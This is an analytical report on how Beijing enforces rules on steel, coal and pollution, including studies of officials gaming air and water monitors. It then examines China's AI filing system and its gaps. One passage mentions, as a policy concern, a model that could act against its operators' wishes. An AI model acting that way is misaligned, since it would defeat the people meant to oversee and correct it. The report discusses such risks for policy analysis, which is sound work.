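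The rules on replacing old furnaces have had less effect than their ratios suggest. According to the Economic Daily's *钢铁行业产能置换重启 按下减量提质加速键* (2026), companies announced plans between 2016 and 2024 to retire about 470 million tonnes of steelmaking capacity and build about 430 million, an average ratio of only 1.09 to 1. If the new furnaces produced 9 per cent more than their official capacity, the reduction would disappear. An industry expert quoted in the article says that technical progress and higher efficiency helped keep supply above demand.

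Beijing suspended capacity replacements in August 2024 and issued stricter rules in 2026. Companies must now retire at least 1.5 tonnes of capacity for each new tonne, or 1.25 tonnes in a merger. At 1.5 to 1, retiring 470 million tonnes would allow only 313 million tonnes of new capacity. Companies have two years to obtain approvals and start building. After a transition period, they will no longer be able to buy replacement rights from unrelated companies.

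Some projects can still replace capacity one for one, including those that make certain special steels or use processes that cut carbon emissions by at least 60 per cent. These exceptions give companies a reason to exaggerate how special or clean a project is. The new rules also limit the number and size of induction furnaces at stainless steel plants, nine years after the national deadline for closing the illegal ones.

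The replacement rules are part of a wider campaign against what officials call "involution", competition in which companies keep expanding and cutting prices until hardly any of them make a profit. Steel companies as a group would benefit if the campaign succeeded, but each would benefit more if the others cut back and it did not. The same is true of the provinces that tax them.

Chinese steelmakers still have a great deal of capacity. By September 2026, 282 companies with a combined capacity of about 940 million tonnes had finished upgrading their plants to the strictest air pollution standard. These companies are only part of the industry, but their capacity nearly matches the whole country's output in 2025.

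### Disobedience and changes of mind

Whether a departure from a target was disobedience depends on what Beijing's rule was at the time and who had the authority to change it. The main episodes divide as follows:

| Episode | Beijing's position | What happened | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiangsu's induction furnaces, to 2016 | Outdated mills should close | At least 63 producers operated or kept them | Disobedience |
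| Hebei Anfeng, to 2016 | New furnaces needed approval | The company built without it | Disobedience |
| Coal plants, 2015 | Provinces could approve them | They approved nearly 200 gigawatts | Delegated power that Beijing later regretted |
| Coal mines, November 2016 | 276 days, then 330 | Mines could work longer | Central reversal |
| Coal plants, 2019–2020 | The energy regulator relaxed its limits | Plans for new plants grew | Central agency's decision |
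| Factories' own coal plants | The State Council banned them in polluted areas | Companies kept building | Disobedience that a central agency tolerated |

The last two rows show why it can be misleading to treat "Beijing" as a single actor. The State Council, the planning agency, the energy regulator and the environmental inspectors are all central bodies, but they wanted different things. A company that built a banned power station while the regulator delayed the detailed rules broke one central body's policy and benefited from another's reluctance to enforce it.

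Some provinces and companies clearly defied central rules. According to Dialogue Earth, central inspectors found that Shanxi had loosened its target for coal's share of energy use from 73 to 80 per cent and still could not meet it. Anhui planned to burn more coal even though the central government required otherwise. *Local government failings lead to smokestack violations in Hebei* (Hou, 2022) reports that a steelmaker in the city of Handan demolished a blast furnace in 2021 and then built another, with a capacity of 1.2 million tonnes, without passing energy and environmental assessments.

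A reversal by Beijing or hidden disobedience of its orders would harm foreign governments relying on a Chinese commitment. But Beijing announced its reversal on coal mining, and a treaty can penalize such reversals or require notice of them. Hidden disobedience is a different problem because Beijing may not know about it.

### How steel and coal differ from CFC-11

Steel and coal plants are far more visible than illegal CFC-11 producers. The industry ministry keeps a list of qualified steelmakers, and in 2018 it removed 11 companies and threatened to remove another 17, according to Caixin's *Government Effectively Shuts Down Rule-Breaking Steelmakers* (2018). It could not have kept such a list of CFC-11 producers. Yet the Hebei government failed to stop Anfeng, even though its steelworks were impossible to miss. Better detection would have helped with CFC-11 and the smallest induction mills,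 but it would not have solved the problem in Hebei.

Steel is also easier to control than foam because it has fewer firms. At least 307 steel companies had completed or partly completed the air pollution upgrade by September 2026, compared with about 3,500 small and medium-sized makers of rigid foam. The induction mills were more like the foam makers. Those in the Jiangsu case had an average capacity of under 200,000 tonnes. Beijing had to rely on provincial searches to find induction mills, much as it later did with foam workshops.

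**State ownership** gives Beijing managers it can summon and dismiss, which it lacked with an unregistered CFC-11 plant, but it does not make those managers put a capacity limit ahead of growth. State-owned companies earned 91.6 per cent of the power sector's revenue in 2010, but they joined the rush to build coal plants because the market rules made it profitable. Local governments could also influence their investments. The National Audit Office found that the large state-owned steelmakers Baosteel and Angang had illegally added capacity between 2011 and 2015, according to Kallanish's *China disgraces Baosteel for previous illegal newly-added capacity* (2017).

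Steel is harder to control than CFC-11 because it brings in more local revenue. Huada was a small producer, but its illegal steel sold for 40 times what a year's output from the hidden CFC-11 plant in Shandong would have fetched. A large steelworks can support a whole county, so local protectionism is a more convincing explanation in Anfeng's case than in that of a foam workshop.

Beijing controlled coal power most tightly when it issued the permits itself, because a company could not openly connect a large power station to the grid without one. Foam makers, by contrast, could buy white agent without central approval.

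## Inspections, campaigns and automatic monitoring

Beijing could hold back coal power by refusing permits, but it depends on local officials to enforce most pollution rules. Since 2015 it has put more pressure on them by sending senior inspectors to the provinces, demanding that whole groups of factories close, and having monitoring stations report directly to Beijing. Inspections and closures can cut pollution within weeks, but much of the effect may fade. The effects of automatic monitoring have lasted longer, though officials concentrate on whatever the monitors record.

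### Inspectors who outrank the bureau

China piloted central environmental inspections in late 2015 and had covered all 31 provincial-level regions of the mainland by the end of 2017, according to *New guideline bolsters green inspections* (Hou, 2025). The teams mainly inspect governments, not factories. Under rules issued by the party leadership and the State Council in June 2019, a serving or recently retired official of ministerial rank leads each team, and one of the environment ministry's leaders is the deputy. The team reports to the party leadership and the State Council, which avoids the problem that a ministry cannot give orders to a province, because the two have equal rank.

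A visit usually lasts about a month. The team may:

- question the province's party secretary and governor individually
- copy files and the minutes of meetings
- take complaints from the public
- demand written explanations
- go down to lower levels of government to check what the province has told it.

The province is responsible for correcting the problems that the team finds. It must draw up a plan and report on its progress, while the team passes cases of negligence to the party's discipline and personnel authorities. Officials risk punishment for lying to inspectors, withholding documents or retaliating against informants, and inspectors risk it for missing a serious problem that they should have found.

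More than 17,000 officials were "held accountable" in the first round, according to *Does the "Miracle Drug" of Environmental Governance Really Improve Air Quality?* (2019). That is about 550 per province, though being "held accountable" can mean as little as a reprimand. Hou reports that over 40,000 companies paid fines totalling 2.46 billion yuan in the same round and its return visits. The average was at most 61,500 yuan, about a quarter of the average fine in the 2018 CFC-11 campaign. Fines of that size would hardly matter to a large company, so most of the pressure must have come through the officials.

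Inspectors also received more than 212,000 complaints from the public. These complaints give Beijing information that county officials might prefer to withhold, but J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, reports that firms frequently send in biased complaints about their rivals.

### After the inspectors leave

Karplus and Wu (2019), in *Crackdowns in Hierarchies*, compared the dates of inspections with frequent readings of sulphur dioxide at individual coal power plants. Concentrations fell by 25 to 27 per cent during the month of an inspection but returned to their previous level within two to three months. Allowing citizens to complain about the plants did not make the improvement last.

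Plants accountable to the central government, which had sent the inspectors, relapsed fastest, while those accountable to local governments stayed clean for longer. This is probably because a city's environment bureau has little power over a company that outranks the city. Local protectionism cannot explain the faster relapse, since these companies answered to Beijing.

*Evaluating the impact of central environmental protection inspection on air pollution* reports more favourable results for inspections. It used daily data on 288 cities from 2015 to 2018 to compare the change in inspected cities with the change elsewhere. Seven measures of pollution fell during the inspections, and air pollution stayed lower for a short time afterwards. Return visits had less effect than first visits. Officials may have learned to wait for the inspectors to leave, or the first visit may have dealt with the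 easiest problems.

The two findings are compatible, because a power plant can change how it runs its sulphur-removal equipment from one day to the next, while a city's air quality also depends on permanent factory closures.

A temporary effect is worth very little if visits are rare. The 2019 rules call for one routine inspection of each province per five-year term of the party's Central Committee. Suppose that emissions fall by 26 per cent for one month and then return to normal in a straight line over two and a half months. The average reduction over the 60 months is

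26% × (1 + 2.5/2) ÷ 60 ≈ 1%

An inspection therefore has to produce lasting changes, such as new equipment or a bureau that keeps checking after the inspectors leave. Return visits and special inspections add some pressure between regular ones.

### Blunt force

The CFC-11 drive and the closure of the induction furnaces were campaigns, in which the centre demands quick results against one kind of violation. Inspectors in a campaign can still test each firm. The political scientist Denise van der Kamp studies a cruder method, "blunt force regulation", in the book *Clean Air at What Cost?*. In a 2023 Made in China Journal interview of the same title, van der Kamp defines it as the use of "indiscriminate, inflexible methods to reduce pollution", such as rapidly closing companies.

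A local official can delay or weaken any step of ordinary enforcement, from the first visit to the final fine, and a superior will find it hard to tell. If the order is to close every factory in the district, the superior only has to check that the factories have stopped operating. Van der Kamp concludes that the closures are meant to frighten bureaucrats, rather than polluters, into obeying, and regards them as a sign of weak control over the bureaucracy.

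Suppose that 40 of a town's 100 factories break a pollution standard, and that an inspector who visits an offender has a 30 per cent chance of proving the violation. Inspecting all 100 factories would catch 12 offenders on average and leave the other 28 operating. Closing all 100 would stop every violation, but it would also shut 60 factories that were obeying the law.

Those 60 lose more than a few weeks' sales. An owner deciding whether to buy cleaner equipment can expect it to save

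(p_dirty − p_clean) × V

where p_dirty and p_clean are the chances that officials will close a dirty or a clean factory, and V is the loss from closure. If V is 2 million yuan and the chances are 50 and 5 per cent, the equipment is worth up to 900,000 yuan to the owner. If officials close clean and dirty factories alike, it is worth nothing as protection against closure. Indiscriminate closures can thus discourage the investment that would make them unnecessary.

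In some cases, a firm's reopening depended on what other firms had discharged as well as on its own cleanup. *Environmental Regulation and Firm-Level Productivity* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2018) describes an internal order from December 2017 in which a city government told a list of polluting firms to stop work until readings at three water monitoring stations on the river met the national standard.

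Van der Kamp finds, using satellite data and city governments' enforcement records, that blunt force reduced pollution, but at "immense cost" to local jobs, revenue and growth. In *Does Chinese Environmental Policy Affect Income Inequality?* (2024), Wei and Zhao find that the central inspections lowered income per person, widened the gap between urban and rural incomes and seem to have reduced manufacturing's share of the economy. They found no significant effect on employment, so the evidence on jobs is mixed, though not every inspection leads to mass closures.

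Beijing has tried to limit blanket shutdowns. The 2019 rules allow officials to be punished for ordering them in response to an inspection, which suggests that officials had been doing so. Local leaders now risk punishment both for ignoring pollution and for stopping it with a blanket shutdown.

### Air data before and after automation

Beijing has less need for inspectors and closures if it can measure pollution itself. For years, however, city governments supplied the air quality figures that Beijing used to judge them.

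A "blue-sky day" was one on which a city's air pollution index stayed below 100. From 2006 to 2010, cities with automatic equipment received up to 20 points for air quality in a national ranking, according to the formula

points = 20 × (p − 0.30) ÷ 0.55

where p is the share of blue-sky days. Anything above 85 per cent earned full marks. Each extra day was worth about a tenth of a point, whether the index stood at 99 or at 40, so a city gained most by shaving a little off the days just above the limit.

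Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, looked for this in daily data from 113 cities for 2001–2010. If nobody alters the figures, days just above the limit should be about as common as days just below it. Their test measures the gap as

θ = ln f⁺ − ln f⁻

where f⁺ and f⁻ are the frequencies of readings immediately above and below the limit. If readings just below are twice as common, θ is −0.69. They applied the test to the concentration of PM10, small airborne particles, because the formula for the index can itself create jumps.

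The test flagged 61 cities, compared with about six expected by chance, and found no sign of manipulation in the other 50. Readings for sulphur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide, which rarely decided whether a day counted as blue, showed no such pattern. Suspicious figures were more common on clear days with little wind, when a false reading would be hard to notice.

Ghanem and Zhang call their evidence suggestive. A city can also increase its blue-sky days honestly, by closing factories or restricting traffic, but these measures should not produce a sharp jump just under the limit, because nobody controls the weather well enough to land there repeatedly. Ghanem, Shen and Zhang (2020) later estimated, in *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation*, that 4 to 16.8 per cent of Beijing's reported blue-sky days each year were false.

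Between 2012 and 2014 the central government connected cities' air-pollution monitors to a national network that published readings every hour. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) compared readings from 654 stations in 123 cities just before and just after each city's switch to automatic reporting, adjusting for weather and season. Reported PM10 jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35 per cent of the average level after the switch.

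Greenstone and colleagues explain that readings began going to the central government in real time, while the PM10 equipment and method stayed the same. Previously, a local bureau could leave out the worst hours or send in a lower number. The air had not become dirtier, since satellite measurements showed no jump. Stricter requirements on how many hours a station must record could not account for the jump in reported PM10 either.

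Of the 74 cities with good enough data to examine separately, 33 showed a statistically significant rise. Poorer and more polluted cities had under-reported more. Ghanem and Zhang had found stronger signs of manipulation in richer cities, but their test detects only tampering around the blue-sky limit, so a city that lowered every reading by a fifth could pass it. The test also measures the strength of the evidence for tampering rather than the size of the tampering.

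The higher readings persisted for at least a year, so the gain in honest reporting lasted, though it did not in itself reduce pollution. Automation gave Beijing figures it could safely base rewards and punishments on.

### Clean water upstream, dirty water downstream

Accurate monitors create a different problem when they cover only some of the pollution. A river station measures pollution from factories upstream but not from those downstream. *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2020) uses this difference to study how local officials respond to being measured.

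They compared factories on either side of 161 stations from 2000 to 2007, with production data on 17,726 firms and emissions data on 9,797. Hydrologists had largely determined where the stations stood, before the readings mattered politically, so firms just above and just below should otherwise have been similar. The researchers estimated

TFP = α₁Down + α₂Dist + α₃(Down × Dist) + industry and station effects + error

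TFP, or total factor productivity, is how much a firm produces from a given amount of labour, capital and materials. Dist is the firm's distance from the station, and Down equals 1 for downstream firms and 0 for the rest. α₁, the number of interest, is the jump in productivity at the station.

In polluting industries, firms just upstream of a monitoring station were at least 24 per cent less productive than those just downstream. They also discharged up to 57 per cent less chemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic water pollution. On average they had one more wastewater treatment system, which cost money but produced nothing to sell. They also paid higher pollution fees, despite polluting less. The effect was limited to firms within about five kilometres of the station, because pollution from further upstream disperses before reaching it.

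Several details point to the ambitions of local officials:

- The gap appeared only after 2003, when Beijing began to link water readings to promotion.
- It was large where the city's party secretary was young enough to be promoted, and small and statistically insignificant where the secretary was close to 57, the customary cut-off.
- It was larger at automatic stations, whose readings are harder to falsify.

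Chinese officials acted as if good results led to promotion, whether or not that was true. They enforced what their superiors could measure, and only where their superiors measured it. Local officials had no CFC-11 readings to improve, so they lacked this incentive to enforce the ban.

He and colleagues found no significant effect on state-owned firms, though their sample of these firms was small. They also found none on firms with fewer than 50 employees, so officials may have left small workshops alone even when a monitor was just downstream.

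More stations reduce the blind spots. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) find that building an automatic station downstream cut wastewater from upstream counties by 22 per cent. But firms and officials can still find gaps. VoxChina's *Pollution in the Rain* examines readings from 147 automatic stations in 2014–2019 for signs that factories store their waste and release it when it rains. *The Consequences of Spatially Differentiated Water Pollution Regulation in China*, by Chen, Kahn and colleagues, reports that officials along the Yangtze had a target for chemical oxygen demand and therefore little reason to spend money on more harmful pollutants that had no target. Polluting businesses also moved upstream, to places with looser rules.

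### Taking the bureaus away from the counties

Someone still has to act on the monitors' readings. There is some evidence that the 2016 reform, which moved control of the environment bureaus from counties to cities and provinces, reduced air pollution. But a city or province may have its own reasons to protect a large employer, as Hebei did with the Anfeng steelworks.

The National People's Congress' *Ecological and Environmental Code of the People's Republic of China* (2026) took effect on 15 August 2026 and strengthens the former county bureaus, which are now local offices of the city bureau. Article 53 allows them to inspect sites, seize equipment and impose penalties in their own name. It also bans swapping samples, forging records and tampering with monitors, as well as ordering others to do so.

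### Routine by 2026

Central inspections have become routine. By May 2025 China had completed two full rounds and three batches of a third, according to an official explanation of that month's new inspection regulations. The regulations require an independent group to review each team's findings. Provinces run their own inspections of city governments, and the party's personnel department must consider the results when it promotes officials. The 2026 code gives the system a legal basis.

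The visits look much as they did in the first round. In May 2026, teams began month-long inspections of seven provincial-level regions (Hou 2026, *China launches new round of central environmental inspections*).

Beijing has also added a yearly assessment of provincial governments. China Daily's *Nation to assess Beautiful China implementation* (2026) describes a 100-point score covering air, water, soil, waste and public satisfaction. The central authorities may summon the leaders of a province that fails and does not correct its problems in time. The assessment adds a check between inspections, but it could reproduce the blue-sky problem if its data are weak. The published outline also does not single out ozone-depleting chemicals.

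It is harder to say whether the inspections have become less effective. Li (2025), in *Environmental inspection teams release findings*, reports that five provinces and three state-owned companies had improved but still had problems. Almost any inspection would find the same, so this doesn't settle the question. The studies that measured the effect on pollution cover only the first round, when the visits were new and frightening. Officials who know roughly when to expect a visit can prepare for it.

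At least air pollution has not rebounded. Tsinghua University's *When the New National Standards Meet the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) reports that an overall index of air pollution in 18 provinces and municipalities fell by 14.1 per cent between 2020 and 2025. Sulphur dioxide fell by 24.6 per cent and fine particles by 11.7 per cent. Inspections may have contributed, but so may cleaner steelworks and falling steel output.

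### Gains that lasted

The evidence suggests that the effects of campaigns do not always fade. They did for sulphur dioxide at coal plants, where equipment was already in place and the operator could save money by using it less. But progress on water pollution continued for years once Beijing set targets for it, helped by treatment plants that firms had already paid for and by monitors that stayed after the inspectors had gone. China's industrial discharges of chemical oxygen demand were 27.6 per cent lower in 2007 than in 2000, and the average reading at river stations improved by more than 0.6 of a grade on a six-grade scale between 2002 and 2007. The readings probably overstate the improvement, because officials were cleaning up just upstream of the stations.

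CFC-11 emissions also kept falling after the national inspections, perhaps because the ministry continued to monitor the carbon tetrachloride plants. The induction furnaces were harder to get rid of because they were cheap to rebuild and scrap metal was available everywhere.

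## How China's AI rules reach developers

Chinese AI companies have to deal with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, mainly when they want to offer a service to the public. China has no single national law on AI, Caixin reported in November 2026, but providers of chatbots and similar services must file them with the regulator, which had 1,245 on its list by the end of October. A company that trains a powerful model and uses it only in-house does not have to file it.

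### From a rule to a filing number

Beijing built the system in three stages. Rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, set up a registry in which companies had to describe their algorithms. Rules on deepfakes followed in January 2023. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which cover chatbots and image generators, took effect in August 2023. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes parts of the earlier rules, such as a duty to "actively transmit positive energy", as too vague to enforce. But officials learned from running the registry which information was useful and what they could realistically ask companies to do.

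The Interim Measures require a security assessment for any service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice means most chatbots open to the public. The provider goes through these steps:

1. It tests its model against a national standard for generative AI, or hires someone to do so.
2. It sends the results to the Cyberspace Administration's branch in its province, along with its user agreement, its list of blocked keywords, its test questions and its rules for labelling training data.
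3. The provincial branch checks the documents, tries out the model and forwards the case to Beijing.
4. The national office reviews the case and issues a filing number.
5. The provider displays the model's name and number in its app and labels the content that the model generates.

A provider cannot launch its service until the regulator is satisfied, although the process is called "filing" rather than approval. Angela Zhang (2025), in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, calls it a licensing requirement and describes China as the first country to have one for such services. Chinese lawyers Zhang cites found the assessment slower and more demanding than those for ordinary online services.

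The standard lists 31 risks, most of which concern what a model says, such as political content, discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. The tester asks the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a separate set of questions it should refuse.

A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model has less to do. It registers the app with the provincial branch of the Cyberspace Administration, which can approve it without sending the case to Beijing. The agency's latest notice on filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), counts 955 of these registrations.

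Provincial branches therefore check every model first, and for many apps theirs is the only check. Each branch belongs to its province's party committee, so it answers to local leaders as well as to the regulator in Beijing. The environment bureaus were in a similar position, but a provincial branch cannot grant a model its filing number by itself.

### Where the 1,245 services are

Filings have grown steadily in 2026, while local registrations have grown much faster. The first row below comes from Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news service, and the last from the regulator's notice. The middle row is the increase in the running totals from the end of June to the end of October, minus the September–October figures.

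| Period in 2026 | New filings | New local registrations |
|---|---|---|
| May–June | 120 | 68 |
| July–August | 124 | 133 |
| September–October | 133 | 224 |

Provincial branches approved 36 per cent of new entries on their own authority in May and June, and 63 per cent in September and October. As more companies build on existing models, local officials handle more of the approvals.

Most of the filings come from Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong, the southern province that includes Shenzhen. Beijing had 325 on 28 October (Beijing Daily, 2026), Shanghai had 213 on 11 November (Eastmoney, 2026) and Guangdong had 266 on 24 November (Yicai). Excluding the batches that Shanghai and Guangdong announced in November, the three account for about 760 filings, or 61 per cent of the national total. The other 28 provincial-level regions of the mainland average about 17 each, so many provincial branches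 have probably examined only a few models.

Local registrations are concentrated too. Yicai counted 352 in Beijing on 19 November, including 106 announced that day, and 278 in Shanghai on 26 November. Even without their latest batches, the two cities had more than half of the national total at the end of October.

These numbers are a poor guide to how many companies could build a dangerous model, because one company can file several services and many are narrow products. The latest 133 include three that run on mobile phones and one designed to interact like a person. The list does not distinguish frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest current level of capability, from makers of customer-service chatbots.

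### What a developer can do without filing

The Interim Measures exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer could train a model far more capable than any on the market and use it for its own research for a year without filing it with regulators. The Measures have no threshold based on computing power or capability and do not require permission to start training.

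The science ministry's ethics regulations, introduced in December 2023, do cover research. They require institutions doing ethically sensitive research to set up review committees. A few kinds of AI work, including work on highly autonomous decision systems that could endanger safety or health, also need a second review by outside experts. But the institution itself has to recognise that its project is sensitive, and its own committee does the first review.

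Other agencies share responsibility for AI, and their influence has shifted. The Cyberspace Administration issued the Interim Measures with six of them: the economic planning agency, the broadcasting regulator, and the ministries of education, science, industry and public security. According to Singer and Sheehan, the science ministry led AI policy after 2017, when the Cyberspace Administration had only a marginal role. The Cyberspace Administration became dominant between 2020 and 2022, as leaders worried about what algorithms were showing to hundreds of millions of people. The planning agency gained influence after ChatGPT appeared and the economy slowed.

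The industry ministry writes technical standards for AI. A vice minister said in August that the country had nearly 200 important ones and that several cities were trying out AI ethics reviews, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026).

No agency is clearly responsible for overseeing a model's development from the first training run to its release. The Cyberspace Administration has the strongest powers, but it normally uses them only when a service is nearly ready.

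### Fines, suspensions and the new Cybersecurity Law

A Chinese ministry's own rules can set only small fines. Larger ones need a State Council regulation or a law passed by the legislature. The main AI rules are still at the ministry level, and the fines reflect this:

| Rule | Highest fine for a company |
|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms, 2022 | 100,000 yuan |
| Generative AI, draft of April 2023 | 100,000 yuan |
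| Generative AI, final version of July 2023 | None of its own |
| Cybersecurity Law: failing to stop banned content, before 2026 | 500,000 yuan |
| Cybersecurity Law: the same offence, since January 2026 | 10 million yuan |

The final Interim Measures refer to other laws for penalties. Where those laws provide no suitable penalty, regulators can issue a warning, order corrections or suspend the service.

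The legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, and the changes took effect on 1 January 2026. The amendments raised fines and added the law's first article on AI. The article commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing infrastructure, and to improving ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. It describes what the government intends to do and gives developers no new duty to obtain approval or limit a model's capabilities.

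The maximum fine of 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million, applies only to the most serious cases. A company with a yearly revenue of 500 million yuan (an assumed figure) takes in that much in about a week. Suspending the company's service would hurt it more, because it would lose revenue every day and its users might move to a competitor. But regulators can't use this penalty against a developer that has no public service.

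Beijing has imposed heavy penalties on technology companies under other laws. Singer and Sheehan mention the $2.8 billion fine on Alibaba for monopolistic practices, around 2,000 times the new maximum in the Cybersecurity Law. That fine, which came during a wider crackdown on the industry between 2020 and 2022, suggests that a large company would be unwise to assume the low fines in the AI rules would limit its punishment if the leadership were determined to stop it.

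### Removed apps and unfiled services

Regulators have usually enforced the AI rules by taking products offline. Zhang reports that by February 2023 they had told Tencent and Ant Group to keep ChatGPT off their platforms. That summer they ordered Apple to remove chatbot apps from its Chinese store, and more than 100 disappeared about two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect. One order to Apple thus removed apps from many developers, though it could not stop anyone from offering a chatbot on a website.

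The Cyberspace Administration also runs campaigns. In April 2025 it began a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI, whose targets included unfiled services. In June it announced that it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products, including apps, agents and "mini-programs" that run inside larger apps. It said it had also removed over 960,000 pieces of content and penalised 3,700 accounts.

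The 3,500 products outnumber the 2,200 services and apps on the two official lists combined sixteen months later. Some of the products had probably complied with the filing rules and broken other rules, but the comparison suggests that many small products reach the public without appearing on either list. As with the CFC-11 inspections, the number that officials caught does not show how many they missed.

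Small unfiled products matter less if they run on filed models, because the developer has already tested the model and can cut off a customer. Products that use a foreign model or an altered copy of an open model lack this protection.

### What cities want from AI companies

Local governments compete for AI companies, much as they once competed for steelworks, because these companies bring investment, jobs and prestige. Lu Xu, a specialist in Chinese law at Lancaster University, told the online magazine Domino Theory that Jiangsu's government feels under pressure because Hangzhou, the capital of neighbouring Zhejiang, has moved ahead. Hangzhou is home to the AI developer DeepSeek and the robot maker Unitree.

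Cities attract companies with grants, tax breaks, cheap offices and computing vouchers, which cover part of the cost of renting computing power. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of such vouchers in July 2025. According to Xu, some local governments also organise auctions between companies that have computing power and those that need it.

Local governments also have a stake in AI through state investment funds. Singer and Sheehan report that officials created an average of 238 government venture capital funds a year between 2013 and 2018, and that the 2017 national AI plan redirected many of them towards AI. These funds were spread more widely across the country than private investors, who concentrated on the coast. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) finds that the state typically holds a minority of an AI company's shares. The state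 influences big decisions through board seats and preferred shares, while the founders usually run the business.

A board seat could help with enforcement, because a director may learn about a training project long before a regulator does. But a city that owns part of the company loses money if a regulator delays the company's product, so the city's director has a reason not to tell the regulator.

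Subsidies similarly give a city both leverage over a developer and a reason not to use it. Suppose a city gives a developer vouchers and free rent worth 15 million yuan a year. Withdrawing them would cost the developer more than the highest fine under the Cybersecurity Law, and officials would not have to prove an offence. But another city might offer the developer the same package, and the first city would lose the company it had spent money to attract. The threat of withdrawal is therefore strongest against companies that cannot easily leave.

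Cheng and Lim conclude that local governments mostly steer AI companies with money and "selective oversight" rather than coercion. They draw on company documents, procurement contracts and cases such as Baidu, Huawei and iFlytek. They explain how this influence works but do not measure whether subsidised companies receive gentler treatment. It is reasonable to suspect that they do, given what happened with polluting factories, but nobody has tested this the way economists tested the effect of water monitors.

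The popularity of OpenClaw in early 2026 showed how quickly central and local priorities can diverge. OpenClaw is an AI agent that can operate a user's device, for example to send emails or find a doctor's appointment. According to Domino Theory, it became a craze in China within a few weeks. Local governments planned subsidised offices and startup grants for people building on it, while central regulators warned of privacy breaches and financial losses.

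The warnings were advice and no rule prohibited the software, so the local governments were not disobeying anyone. Alfred Wu of the National University of Singapore expected a ministry to regulate such agents eventually. China reacted faster than other countries to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, but the Interim Measures still took almost nine months to come into force. Local subsidies can establish a new kind of product in much less time.

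### Lenient, fragmented or tightening?

Researchers disagree about how firmly Beijing controls AI companies. Angela Zhang argues that its approach is deliberately lenient. In Zhang's view, the generative AI rules give the Chinese public little protection and serve mainly to signal to ministries, investors and companies that the state wants the industry to grow. The government makes AI policy, but it also invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it cannot easily commit to strict regulation. American restrictions on chip exports have made it even less willing to hold its companies back. Zhang warns that leniency could let dangers build up until they cause an accident.

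The history of the Interim Measures supports this reading. The April 2023 draft required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data and outputs, a standard no developer could have met. Chinese scholars published objections, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and the version published three months later was much less strict.

Beijing's leniency may not last. Zhang first circulated the argument in 2024, when the economy was weak and Chinese models were behind American ones. Singer and Sheehan see a cycle in which Beijing loosens control when it feels technologically vulnerable and tightens it when it feels strong. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, the two main influences on policy conflicted. Beijing's restored confidence favored tighter control, but the economy was still weak, which favored leniency.

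Jason Wu's *Techno-Federalism* (2025) puts more emphasis on divided authority, arguing that technology companies in both China and the United States have become regulators alongside central and local governments. The companies use local protectionism and differences between jurisdictions to get the rules they want. Wu accepts that authority is more centralised in China, but sees both countries moving towards fragmented regulation.

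Adam Bartley sees local governments and private companies coming under pressure to follow Beijing's goals as the party increasingly treats AI as a matter of national security. He considers this a growing challenge to the theory of fragmented authoritarianism, though the result is still a hybrid of central coordination and local autonomy.

Qiheng Chen of the Asia Society told Domino Theory that regulators scrutinize the big AI companies most closely, partly because compliance is more expensive for startups. The reasoning is that officials need not worry about the "small potatoes" if the large platforms obey.

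These accounts partly describe different activities. Beijing makes the final decision on filing a model, as Bartley's account would suggest. Provinces register apps and hand out subsidies, which leaves room for the bargaining that Wu describes. The lighter procedure for apps built on filed models also fits Chen's point. Chen and Xu, in *State, Society, and Market*, add that companies and social groups help create the rules, so an analysis of levels of government alone will be incomplete.

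The filing figures cannot settle the argument. Companies may file in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong because those branches are easy to deal with, or because their offices are there. A better test would compare how provinces treated the same violation and check whether companies that received local money got lighter penalties.

Concentrating on large companies is a sensible way to control what most people see, because large platforms have most of the users, but it is a riskier way to control what models can do. DeepSeek was a startup when it released a model that put China at the global frontier, and Singer and Sheehan write that even China's leaders seemed surprised. A regulator that chose its targets by number of users could have overlooked the company before that release.

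### Rules about content and rules about capabilities

Most of the enforcement record concerns the content AI products produce or show. A service needs a security assessment if it might influence public opinion, and its outputs must uphold "core socialist values". According to Zhang, Beijing regulated AI so early mainly because it feared losing control over public discussion. In 2018 the authorities temporarily removed Toutiao, ByteDance's news app, from app stores because its algorithm had recommended inappropriate content. Chen and Xu's two main examples of AI governance are content regulation and the protection of children.

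This record is weak evidence of how well Beijing could limit dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to help someone design a biological weapon or to act against its operators' wishes. An official can check a chatbot's politics by typing questions into it, and so can millions of users. A dangerous capability may appear only under expert testing, or in a version that the developer has never released. A model can also meet the 90 per cent requirement while giving unacceptable answers to 100 out of 1,000 test questions. Beijing may be able to tolerate that rate for offensive remarks, but not for working instructions to make a weapon.

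Local officials also have a stronger motive to enforce censorship. It protects the party's hold on power, so they know that a failure could damage their careers. To enforce a limit on capabilities, they would have to restrain companies that they are subsidising, to prevent a danger that might never materialise and that they could not see for themselves.

The filing system would still be useful for controlling capabilities. The Cyberspace Administration already has a list of public models, staff who test them, and the power to keep them off the market. It could add tests for dangerous capabilities without a new organisation. The larger gap is that the system doesn't cover the months before a company applies.

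Beijing has said it intends to regulate that period too. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the economic planning agency, promised faster work on a "foundational, comprehensive" AI law and safety standards covering the whole life cycle of AI systems. According to National Business Daily, Wang also said the government would push companies to disclose safety risks promptly and report incidents and vulnerabilities themselves.

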